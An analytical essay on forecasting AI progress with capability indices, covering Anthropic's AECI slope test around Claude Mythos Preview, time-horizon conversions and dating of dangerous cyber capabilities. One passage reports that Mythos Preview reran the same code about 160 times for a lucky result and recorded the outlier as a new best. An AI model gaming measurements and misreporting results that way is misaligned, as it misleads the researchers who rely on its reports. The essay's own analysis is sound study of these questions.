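| 25% | 70% | 47% | 38% |
| 50% | 88% | 72% | 65% |

At the average false-alarm rate, someone who gave a doubling a 10% chance should still think it probably hasn't happened, even after one alarm. Ho and colleagues therefore recommend using the test to prompt further investigation and combining it with other evidence.

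The absence of an alarm is more informative than an alarm. If the test missed one real doubling in ten, the absence of an alarm would lower a 10% probability of a doubling to about 2%. This supports Anthropic's decision to use the slope mainly to rule out a speed-up. But the absence of an alarm is only evidence against changes at least as large as the threshold, and the 2024 speed-up fell just short of it.

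### Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

The AECI in the Mythos Preview card covers about 300 models. Anthropic warns against comparing AECI scores directly with public ECI scores, because few results connect the internal benchmarks to the public data.

For the slope, Anthropic takes its own record-setting models, each in its best-scoring configuration. It then departs from Ho and colleagues in one important way. Instead of letting the fit choose the breakpoint, it tries three, one at each of the three models before the newest. This suits a company that wants an early warning, but it puts the breakpoint where there is least data after it. (Epoch AI's test for 2024 excluded breakpoints in the last tenth of the record dates.)

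The slope after the breakpoint was between 1.86 and 4.3 times the slope before it. The slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 AECI points a year with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 with the breakpoint at Claude Opus 4.6, which was released two and a half months later.

Anthropic checked the result by leaving out families of benchmarks and groups of models. It found the ratio relatively stable, although it concluded in the card that the size of the bend varied significantly across such changes. It also refitted the index for each past release date, using only the data available then, to check whether every new model looks like a break at first. It considered the choice of benchmarks the greatest uncertainty. Most of its benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, so few scores helped measure how far above its predecessors the model was.

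At first, outsiders could check little of this because Anthropic published the scores only as a plot. *Predicting Time Horizon from Anthropic's Internal ECI*, by the statistical consultant behind abstatisticalconsulting, uses values read off that plot.

### One model at the end of a line

The gap between 1.86 and 4.3 comes mostly from how the ratios are calculated, rather than from a disagreement about how fast Anthropic is progressing, because both ratios depend on a single new score.

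Suppose the older models lie on a line with slope b, and the newest lies g points above it. If the breakpoint is at the model just before the newest, and the time between the two is Δt, then

slope ratio = 1 + g/(b × Δt)

According to the Claude Opus 4.7 card, as a reader quotes it online, the line for Anthropic's record-setting models up to Opus 4.6 rises 13.6 AECI points a year (the slope b), and Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above that line.

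Anthropic announced Mythos Preview 61 days after releasing Opus 4.6. The old line would have risen by 2.3 points in that time, so the formula gives a ratio of 1 + 5.8/2.3, or about 3.6. If the breakpoint is moved back to Opus 4.5, the second line has more time to rise and must also pass near Opus 4.6. In that case, if Opus 4.6 was exactly on the old line, the same 5.8 points give a ratio of about 1.9.

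The ratio is just as sensitive to the date. If Anthropic had announced the same model with the same score two months later, the ratio would have been 1.8 instead of 3.6. A four-point error in the score, about the margin Anthropic later reported for Claude Mythos 5, would change the ratio to 1.8 or 5.3.

The baseline slope also changed between cards, from about 15.7 in the Mythos Preview card to 13.6 in the Opus 4.7 card nine days later, presumably because Anthropic had updated the data. A slope of 67.4 implies that the best score rose by about 11 points in those 61 days, but the figures in the later card imply about 8. The distance from the old line is a better summary than the ratio because it doesn't require dividing by a few weeks.

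### What the next models showed

If the pace had changed for good, later models would have moved further and further above the old line. Anthropic's cards through July 2026 fit a one-off jump better:

| Model | Release in 2026 | AECI | Position relative to the old line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April | 158.3 | 5.8 above |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 154.1 | 1.0 above |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May | 155.5 | On trend |
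| Claude Mythos 5 | 9 June | 161.3 | Above, by about as much as Mythos Preview |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 162.1 | Above |

The first three scores come from the Opus 4.8 card, for which Anthropic used only 11 evaluations. The last two come from the Opus 5 card. Anthropic refits the index for each card, so comparisons between the two groups are rough.

Claude Mythos 5 was the first real test. Anthropic reported a jump above the historical line similar in size to the one for Mythos Preview, and concluded that progress was continuing at a roughly constant rate. The scores suggest that this was not a second jump on top of the first, though the wording could be read that way. Over the 63 days between the two models, the score rose by 3.0 points, while the historical line would have risen by 2.3. A second jump of 5.8 points would have put Mythos 5 at about 166.

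Opus 5 followed in July with the highest AECI score so far, 162.1, but its 95% interval was 158.0 to 167.3. Anthropic considers it statistically indistinguishable from Mythos 5 and leaves it out of the slope calculation. Including it would have lowered the later slope slightly, because it gained less than a point in about six weeks.

Among the Opus models alone, the score rose by 8 points from Opus 4.7 to Opus 5 in a little over three months, about twice the old pace. Opus 5 was the first Opus model above the old trend. Anthropic doesn't read this as another change in slope, and the simplest explanation is that the Opus models caught up with a level the Mythos models had already reached. The margins of error are wide enough that half of the apparent catch-up could be noise.

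### Bigger, luckier or catching up

Several explanations for the jump, including model size, do not involve AI speeding up research. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that Anthropic conceded Opus 4.7 was weaker than Mythos Preview when it released the model. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the newsletter writer thezvi noted that Opus 4.7 fell almost exactly on the old line and inferred that Mythos was above it because it was larger.

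Mythos Preview was about 4.5 points ahead of Opus 4.7. If AECI points are similar to ECI points, and ten times the training compute adds about 9 points, roughly three times the compute would account for the gap. That is plausible for a new and larger tier of models, but Anthropic hasn't published the actual figure. It attributes the gains to research advances, though size could also have contributed.

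Mythos Preview's score could also have been high by chance. That was a reasonable suspicion in April, but it is less convincing now that Mythos 5 and Opus 5 have also scored above the old line. Each of their scores is based on more benchmarks than the 11 used for the Opus 4.8 card. The jump was probably real, though chance may have exaggerated it.

A third reading is that Mythos Preview was exceptional only by Anthropic's standards. The writer Ramez Naam had a Claude Opus model convert Mythos Preview's AECI score to the public scale, where it looked much less impressive. That conversion is doubtful, since the chart's value for Claude 3 Opus doesn't match Epoch AI's. But Epoch has now scored Claude Fable 5, the version of Mythos 5 that Anthropic released to the public, and that score is better evidence for Naam's general point.

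Fable 5 scored 162.5 on the public index, only half a point above the line for record-setting models from all companies, so the frontier as a whole stayed on trend. Claude Opus 4.5 had been about four points below that line in November 2025. Anthropic therefore rose by nearly five points relative to the industry on this index, not far from the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview beat the company's own trend.

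For these recent models the two indices also agree better than Anthropic's warning might suggest:

| Model | AECI | Epoch's ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 / Fable 5 | 161.3 | 162.5 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 162.1 | 161.6 |

They differ on which model is better, but the gap is less than a point either way. So the jump in Anthropic's index looks real, and it seems largely to reflect Anthropic moving from behind the frontier to the front of it. A company could do that by using AI in its research, training a larger model, or having a good idea.

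### Who gets the credit?

Anthropic gives four reasons for thinking that AI did not cause a doubling before Mythos Preview.

Anthropic first asked the people who made the underlying advances, and they said the AI models of the time had given them no significant help. This is the most direct evidence, but Anthropic admits it is also the hardest to substantiate, because the details are commercially sensitive. Anthropic gave external reviewers more information, but everyone else has to rely on its account of whether its own product has crossed a line that would oblige the company to act.

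The second reason is that any acceleration that went into building Mythos Preview came from earlier models, so the bend can't show what Mythos Preview itself contributes. This is correct, but it also means the index would detect an acceleration late. Anthropic's staff could use an early version of Mythos Preview from 24 February, and the company released Mythos 5 three and a half months later. Even if a model transformed research on its first day, the scores wouldn't reflect it until its successors appeared, and the test would then need more months to detect a new slope.

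Anthropic also argues that making individual researchers more productive speeds up overall progress by much less. In an informal opt-in poll, its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of widely spread answers). But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, which AI assistance doesn't supply. Anthropic calculates that overall progress sped up less than twofold, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times the reported productivity gain.

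This calculation is the crux, and others get a different answer. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimates that a fourfold gain in productivity would speed up progress by a factor of about 1.75. Both views can be written as

speed-up = (productivity gain)^e

where e measures how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic's claim that a doubling takes a gain of about 40 implies an e of 0.19, and Greenblatt's estimate implies 0.40.

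| | e | Speed-up from a fourfold gain | Gain needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.19 | 1.3 | about 40 times |
| Greenblatt | 0.40 | 1.75 | about 5.6 times |

The threshold is far away on Anthropic's figures. On Greenblatt's, a rise in productivity from 4 times to 5.6 times would reach it, and the survey isn't precise enough to distinguish 4 from 5.6. The slope can't resolve this either, because a factor of 1.3 or 1.75 is too small for the detection test to flag.

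Anthropic's last reason is that when it followed up early claims of large research contributions by Mythos Preview, the contributions turned out to be smaller than claimed. Some apparent discoveries were careful execution of a person's plan. Anthropic looked only into positive claims, so it may have missed contributions that nobody had noticed, a limitation it partly acknowledges.

Anthropic based its decision more on daily experience than on any of these. In daily use, Mythos Preview did not seem close to replacing its researchers, especially senior ones. In one case, the model reran essentially the same code about 160 times to get a lucky measurement, then recorded an outlier as a new best. However, in an external test, Mythos Preview rediscovered four of five key insights from an unpublished machine-learning project, while Opus 4.6 found two. Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview was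 below the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

By July, Anthropic was also citing internal measures of how much its researchers use AI and what they produce with it. It found a meaningful acceleration, mostly in engineering work, but no sustained doubling due to AI and no sudden change when Opus 5 arrived. These measures provide evidence about the cause of an acceleration, which the AECI can't, but Anthropic publishes only some of them.

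METR's reported estimates are less reassuring. They show AECI scores rising faster since October 2025 and the pace of progress at one company roughly doubling by November 2026. The speed-up may have started later than October, because a trend fitted with connected straight lines can make a sudden jump look like a bend that began earlier. If the doubled pace lasts, the only dispute will be over its cause.

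### A loop that the slope would miss

AI could also be speeding up research a great deal without doubling the slope. With the average compute coefficient from Ho and colleagues, growth in training compute adds about 6.4 ECI points a year and better methods add about 7.1. If AI doubled the rate at which methods improve, the total would rise from 13.5 to 20.6 points a year. The slope would be only 1.5 times as steep, which would not trigger an alarm set at 2. Methods would have to improve 2.9 times as fast to double the slope without faster growth in compute.

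Slower growth in compute could completely hide a speedup from AI. If compute doubled each year instead of growing fivefold, its contribution would drop to 2.8 points. AI could then make methods improve 50% faster and the slope would barely change. A steady slope therefore rules out AI-driven acceleration only if nothing else is slowing down. To draw that conclusion safely, a developer would have to publish the growth in its training and research compute alongside its ability scores.

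## How are these slopes turned into dates for dangerous capabilities?

A forecaster who wants a date for a dangerous capability picks the ability at which a model would have it, measures how far the trend still has to rise, and divides that distance by the slope. The division is easy. Picking the ability is much harder, and no developer or government appears to have published a capability threshold in index points. (Anthropic comes closest, since it watches the slope of its AECI for signs that AI is speeding up research.)

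### Ten points at three speeds

Take a hypothetical threshold of 175 ECI points. If A₀ is the trend's value on date t₀, b is the slope and T is the threshold, the trend reaches the threshold on

date = t₀ + (T − A₀)/b

Epoch AI's line for record-setting models stood at 165.0 on 27 August 2026, 10 points below 175. At 14 points a year, it takes 261 days to reach 175, which puts the date in mid-May 2027.

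The slope may change, so the table also uses two others. The faster is 18 points a year, the top of the interval for the pace after the 2024 breakpoint. The slower is about 8 points a year, the pace before the breakpoint, which could return if growth in training compute slowed sharply.

| Threshold | 18 points a year | 14 points a year | 8 points a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | December 2026 | January 2027 | April 2027 |
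| 175 | March 2027 | May 2027 | November 2027 |
| 180 | June 2027 | September 2027 | July 2028 |

An error in the slope shifts the predicted date more when the threshold is further away. The dates for a threshold of 170 span four months, and those for 180 span more than a year. A slowdown also shifts the date more than a speed-up of the same size. For a threshold of 175, raising the slope from 14 to 18 makes the date two months earlier, while lowering it to 10 makes the date more than three months later.

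The calculation should start from the trend line, not from the latest record. GPT-6 Astra scored 167 on 3 September, 1.7 points above the line. Starting from that score with a slope of 14 points a year gives the end of March 2027, six weeks earlier than starting from the line, because it treats Astra's lead as permanent.

### From the line to an actual model

A model may reach 175 earlier or later than the line does. Record-setting models have arrived every 53 days on average since September 2024, so the line can pass a threshold weeks before anyone releases a model at that level. But a typical record lands 1.2 points above or below the line, and one that lands above it could cross the threshold early. Based on those two figures, the first record above a threshold comes about three weeks after the line reaches it, on average.

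The range around that average is wide. The upper edge of Epoch AI's 90% prediction band passes 175 in early December 2026. The published band ends on 1 January 2027, but if its lower edge keeps rising at the same pace, it reaches 175 in September 2027. A new record of exactly 175 would therefore be unsurprising at any time in those nine months, even if the trend did not change.

The threshold is also uncertain. At 14 points a year, each point of error in the threshold moves the date by 26 days. Suppose the forecaster thinks 175 could be wrong by 5 points either way, which moves the date by about four months. If that error is independent of the errors in the trend, the two combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. For a threshold 10 points away, a forecast made in August 2026 then has a range of more than a year, from about mid-October 2026 to early November 2027.

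The date also depends on who needs to have access to the model. A developer's staff can use a new model before the public can. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Claude Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it. The date is later for misuse that requires a model anyone can download. Open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by about four months in 2026, so a date of May 2027 would become September 2027.

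### Where on the scale is the danger?

One way to choose a threshold is to pick a benchmark that tests the dangerous skill and decide which score would be worrying. The item-response equation then gives the matching ability:

T = D + ln(s/(1 − s))/α

Here s is the worrying score.

WeirdML doesn't test dangerous capabilities, but it shows how much the date depends on s, the score chosen as the warning level. WeirdML has a difficulty (D) of 145.4 and a discrimination (α) of 0.08, so the threshold is 167 if s is 85% and 182 if s is 95%. If the index rises 14 points a year, those two thresholds are 13 months apart. On ARC-AGI, which has the same difficulty but a discrimination of 0.21, the gap is five months. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks, and so has low discrimination, is therefore a poor basis for a date.

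Evaluators also have to decide how much effort to put into getting a good score from the model. Pimpale and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified with a simple set of tools, and it solved about 33% of the tasks. The best public set-up for the same model reached 62.2%. If the benchmark's discrimination is between those of WeirdML and ARC-AGI, the better set-up was worth 6 to 15 ECI points, or five months to a year of progress. If evaluators calibrate a threshold with simple tools, the predicted dates will be too late for an attacker who has good tools.

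### From points to hours

Another way to choose a threshold is to state it as a length of task. The line that Ho and colleagues fitted to METR's 50% time horizons provides the conversion:

minutes = exp(3.69C − 4.58)

C is ability in the paper's units. In ECI points, the formula gives a horizon of roughly 8.2 × exp(0.155 × (ECI − 130)) minutes. A model at 150 should have a horizon of about 3 hours, one at 165 about 31 hours, and one at 175 about 146 hours, or between three and four working weeks.

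The formula also works in reverse. A forecaster who thinks the danger begins when a model can do a month of skilled work, about 167 hours, would put the threshold at 176.

The fit has an R² of 0.85, so the typical error is about 0.39 times the spread of the log horizons (the square root of 0.15). If that spread is two doublings, a typical prediction is off by a factor of about 1.7. Four models with METR estimates show the conversion at work:

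| Model | Ability, units | Predicted horizon | METR's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.60 | 4 minutes | 4 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 91 minutes |
| Grok 4 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | 110 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2.86 | 6.5 hours | about 12 hours |

Claude Opus 4.6 is the only real test of the conversion, because it came out after the fit. Its ability comes from its ECI score of 155.0, and the resulting prediction is nearly half below METR's estimate. However, METR had revised its task suite in the meantime, and its estimate falls to about 7 hours without the public tasks, so the conversion may have done better than the table suggests.

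Because the scale is logarithmic, a twofold error in hours shifts the estimated date by only about four months, or 4.5 ECI points. Extrapolation is the larger risk, because the models used in the fit had horizons of a few hours at most, far below the 146-hour threshold.

### A forecast for October 2028

Ho and colleagues extended their trend of 0.55 units a year to forecast that the best model's ability would reach about 4.4 units by October 2028. That is about 192 ECI points, slightly below the 195 that Epoch's newer line gives for the same month. They used the conversion to translate this ability into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with a 95% interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks.

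Putting 4.4 into the formula gives about 115,000 minutes, or 1,920 hours. That is 11 weeks of 168 hours, or 48 working weeks of 40 hours. The published interval suggests 168-hour weeks, because it then corresponds to abilities of 4.0 to 4.7 units, which include 4.4. With 40-hour weeks, it would correspond to 3.6 to 4.3 units, which exclude it.

So the 17 weeks are probably weeks of continuous work, with no nights or weekends off. METR measures a task's length by the hours a person spends on it, so 17 such weeks equal about 71 working weeks, roughly four times what an employee works in four months.

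The remaining gap between 11 and 17 weeks probably comes from rounding and slightly different inputs. The paper's text adds 1.65 units to the best score and a caption adds 1.8, which gives 4.30 and 4.45 units for 2028. A difference of only 0.15 units on the ability scale multiplies the predicted horizon by 1.7.

The paper also gives two inconsistent doubling times for the horizon, about 5 months in the text and about 4 in a footnote. The footnote is right, because a slope of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, each year, which is a doubling every 4.1 months. A doubling every 5 months would need a slope of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the interval for the trend. For a threshold five doublings away, the two figures give dates about five months apart.

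### Is an hour always the same size?

The conversion assumes that every tenfold increase in task length requires the same gain in ability. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested this assumption on METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's method assumes a straight-line relationship between the logarithm of the time a task takes humans and the task's difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian allowed the relationship to curve. The curve predicted results on tasks left out of the fit better than the straight line did on all 12 of their measures of accuracy.

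The curve is nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes and close to straight elsewhere. A task that takes a person half an hour is hardly more difficult for an AI model than one that takes a few minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

This affects the dates because a single straight line averages the easy stretch with the hard ones. The line should therefore understate how much ability each doubling of task length takes above 30 minutes, and so make thresholds of days or weeks look somewhat too close. But nobody knows whether the curve stays straight for tasks much longer than METR's.

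Nguyen and Fithian also plotted the models' abilities without converting them to time. After rescaling, these abilities were almost identical to METR's published horizons, and matched them more closely than the horizons from the improved fit did. METR's chart may therefore show ability on an axis labelled in hours. That would help explain why the ECI predicts METR's results so well, but it would also make the agreement weaker evidence about real task lengths.

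The time a task takes humans may be a poor guide to its difficulty for AI in fields other than software. Nguyen and Fithian point to earlier work that found only a weak link between human time and AI success in video understanding and in a broad range of economically relevant tasks. The conversion from software is therefore not a safe basis for a threshold such as "a month of laboratory work".

### A second conversion, and a later date

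Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, built a similar conversion from individual tasks instead of benchmark averages. They combined METR's tasks with SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work tasks) and Cybench (hacking challenges), then fitted the two-parameter item-response model to whether each AI model succeeded at each task. About half of the model-task pairs had results, but that seems to be enough, because the ranking of tasks by difficulty hardly changed (a correlation of 0.97) when the researchers removed half of those results and refitted.

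Liu and colleagues used METR's human times to convert task difficulty into hours. On METR's 170 tasks, the logarithm of human time rose linearly with difficulty (R² = 0.81), and each extra unit of difficulty multiplied the time by 2.26. They used this line to estimate human times for the other tasks, including ones nobody had timed.

Cybench lists how long the first human team in a competition took to solve each task, which provides a check on the estimates. The estimates were within a factor of two of that time for 92.3% of the tasks, but the R² was a modest 0.45. The check also left out every task that no AI model had solved, and these hardest tasks are the most relevant to a threshold that models have yet to reach.

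The resulting trend is slower than the one from the ECI. The best model in the data had a horizon of about 2 hours, and the horizon doubled about every 6 months. The difference has a large effect on dates. Take a threshold of 40 hours, one working week:

- The conversion by Ho and colleagues puts 40 hours at 167 ECI points, which Epoch's line reached in October 2026.
- With *BRIDGE*, going from 2 hours to 40 takes 4.3 doublings, or 26 months. Counted from November 2025, when Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, the top model in that analysis, this gives January 2028.

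The two dates are 15 months apart. Part of the gap comes from the doubling time, since a single trend that includes the slower years before 2024 will understate the recent pace. That is one reason to prefer the earlier date. Another is that Claude Opus 4.6 had a measured horizon of around 12 hours in February 2026. At one doubling every six months, a 2-hour horizon in November would have grown to less than 3 hours by February.

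Liu and colleagues calibrate their scale with METR's human times and include METR's tasks in their data, so their result supports METR's exponential trend less strongly than they suggest by presenting it as independent. Any error in METR's estimates of how long the hardest tasks take would carry over to their result. Their ranking of models differs from Epoch's, with Claude Opus 4.5 ahead of Gemini 3 Pro, and they attribute this mostly to the choice of benchmarks.

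### One jump, several dates

The essay *Over eight months of progress in two* uses index points to forecast a date for automated AI research. Its author read a gain of about 8 AECI points from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Mythos Preview off Anthropic's chart and converted it into 2.86 doublings of the time horizon, which takes it from 12 hours to 87 hours.

This conversion assumes about 2.8 points per doubling. At 4.5 points per doubling, the rate Ho and colleagues found for the public index, the same gain is 1.8 doublings and the horizon is 42 hours. Neither figure is clearly right, because Anthropic's points and Epoch's are different units.

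The author then projected the horizon forward, assuming that the faster pace lasted and the horizon doubled every month. By the end of 2026, models would complete tasks that take a person more than five years. The author also entered this doubling time into the AI Futures Model, a tool for forecasting when AI systems will automate AI research. The resulting forecast for an AI system that can do all such research was about February 2027. With a doubling time of two months, the forecast was August 2027.

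The author did not think a monthly doubling was likely and thought the jump was probably an outlier. Anthropic's later models also suggest that the faster pace didn't last. Claude Opus 4.7, announced nine days after Mythos Preview, was back on the company's old trend, and Claude Mythos 5 was only about as far above it as Mythos Preview had been. Even so, the author put roughly even odds on AI being able to automate all AI research before 2028. A forecast date can depend heavily on a slope fitted through a single new model.

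### From general ability to hacking

Forecasting a date for a specific danger also requires linking general ability to the skill in question. Pimpale and colleagues did this for Cybench in 2025. They fitted a straight line from release date to a model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, and an S-curve from the Elo rating to the Cybench score, using 17 models that they had tested themselves. They forecast a score for January 2026 of 55% with simple tools and 66% with the best public ones. They also drew 10,000 bootstrap samples to get a range of dates for a score of 90%. They warned that the forecast might be too cautious because it did not account for models that use more computing power on each answer.

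The same two steps work with the ECI instead of the Elo rating, as long as the link between general ability and the benchmark holds for new models. Ho and colleagues advise forecasters to check this before extrapolating to any single benchmark. They cite an analysis of much the same data that found a second dimension of ability, called "Claudiness", which combines strong coding with weak mathematics and vision. A model high on that dimension could be better at hacking than its index score suggests. Cybench is the only test of hacking among the 38 benchmarks in their fit, so even a large improvement in hacking would barely raise the index.

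Something like this may have happened in spring 2026. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures the length of cybersecurity tasks, in expert time, that AI models can complete 80% of the time. In November 2025, it estimated that this horizon doubled every 8 months. By February 2026, it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Two new models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, then substantially exceeded both trends, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*.

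GPT-5.5 appears in both data sets, so its cyber results can be compared with its general ability. It scored 158.7 on the ECI in April 2026, 1.5 points below Epoch AI's line for that date. The more expensive GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the line, well inside the prediction band. A forecaster who watched only the index would have missed that the cyber results were far ahead of schedule.

In a rough example, the change in pace moves the projected date of an 8-hour horizon by about 16 months. AISI gives Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, an 80% horizon of 16 minutes. Reaching 8 hours takes 4.9 doublings, which would happen around January 2029 at one doubling every 8 months and around September 2027 at one every 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, well over a year before the earlier of those dates, completed all six of the suite's tasks of 8 hours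 or more on every attempt. Sonnet 4.5 may have been somewhat below the frontier, and success on six long tasks is not a full estimate of the horizon, but neither point comes close to explaining a gap that large.

### How far ahead was cyber?

The direction of the surprise is more certain than its size. The longest task in the suite takes an expert 12 hours, so if a model completes nearly every task, we can't tell how long tasks would have to be before it started to fail. Only six tasks take 8 hours or more, and few people have attempted them. Experts were timed on just over a third of all the tasks, and the other lengths are estimates.

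AISI also limits each attempt to 2.5 million tokens. Without this limit, success rates are so high that no horizon can be calculated. The limit keeps models comparable over time, but a real attacker wouldn't face it. In separate tests with up to 100 million tokens, performance still seemed likely to improve with more tokens. A date projected from the capped trend would therefore be too late for an attacker with a large token budget.

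AISI had run a common robustness check, removing one model at a time from the data, and found that the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. This suggests that no single model determined the old trend, but the check could not rule out a later change of pace. The next two models were both far above the trend line.

Before those two models, cyber skills and general software skills had improved at about the same rate. AISI calculates from METR's data that the 80% horizon for software tasks doubled every 4.2 months from late 2024, or every 4.0 months if Claude Mythos Preview is included. The link between the two fields had looked stable for more than a year, so a forecaster might well have relied on it.

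A capability can also appear between releases. AISI tests whether models can carry out multi-step attacks on two simulated company networks. A newer version of Claude Mythos Preview completed one of them, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts, after every earlier model had failed. Because the newer version kept the same name and announcement date, a regression on release dates cannot capture this gain.

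Even complete success on these networks doesn't show whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold, because the networks had no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. AISI therefore could not tell whether Claude Mythos Preview would succeed against a well-defended system. AISI also states that its evidence on the pace of progress does not show when AI will reach any particular capability threshold.

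### Indices for a single danger

An index built only from tasks in the dangerous field would not have to rely on the weak link between general ability and the specific skill. *CWE-bench* (2026) includes such an index for defensive cybersecurity. It fits a Rasch model, a simpler item-response model in which all tasks have the same discrimination, to results from 250 tasks that each AI agent attempted four times. The strongest group of agents uses Claude Opus 5.5, Muse Wonder, Gemini 4 Argon and GPT-6 Astra.

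The fit places 66 of the 250 tasks (95% interval 48 to 78) above the strongest agent's ability, so that agent should solve each of them less than half the time. A forecaster can use such an index to make a threshold concrete by pointing to the tasks that a dangerous model would have to solve.

The benchmark doesn't yet give a date. Its agents all use recent models, so there is no slope to divide the distance by until someone runs the same tasks on models from earlier years. The distance to the hardest tasks is also uncertain. If no agent solves a task, the results show only that its difficulty is high, and the estimated distance depends mostly on the assumptions of the fit. Forecasters most need that distance for capabilities that no model has yet shown. The benchmark also tests defence, and skill at fixing a weakness may grow at a different rate from skill at exploiting one.

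No comparable public index appears to exist for biological dangers. None of the 38 benchmarks that Ho and colleagues used is devoted to biology, so the general slope is even weaker evidence about when models could help someone make a biological weapon than about when they could carry out a serious cyberattack.
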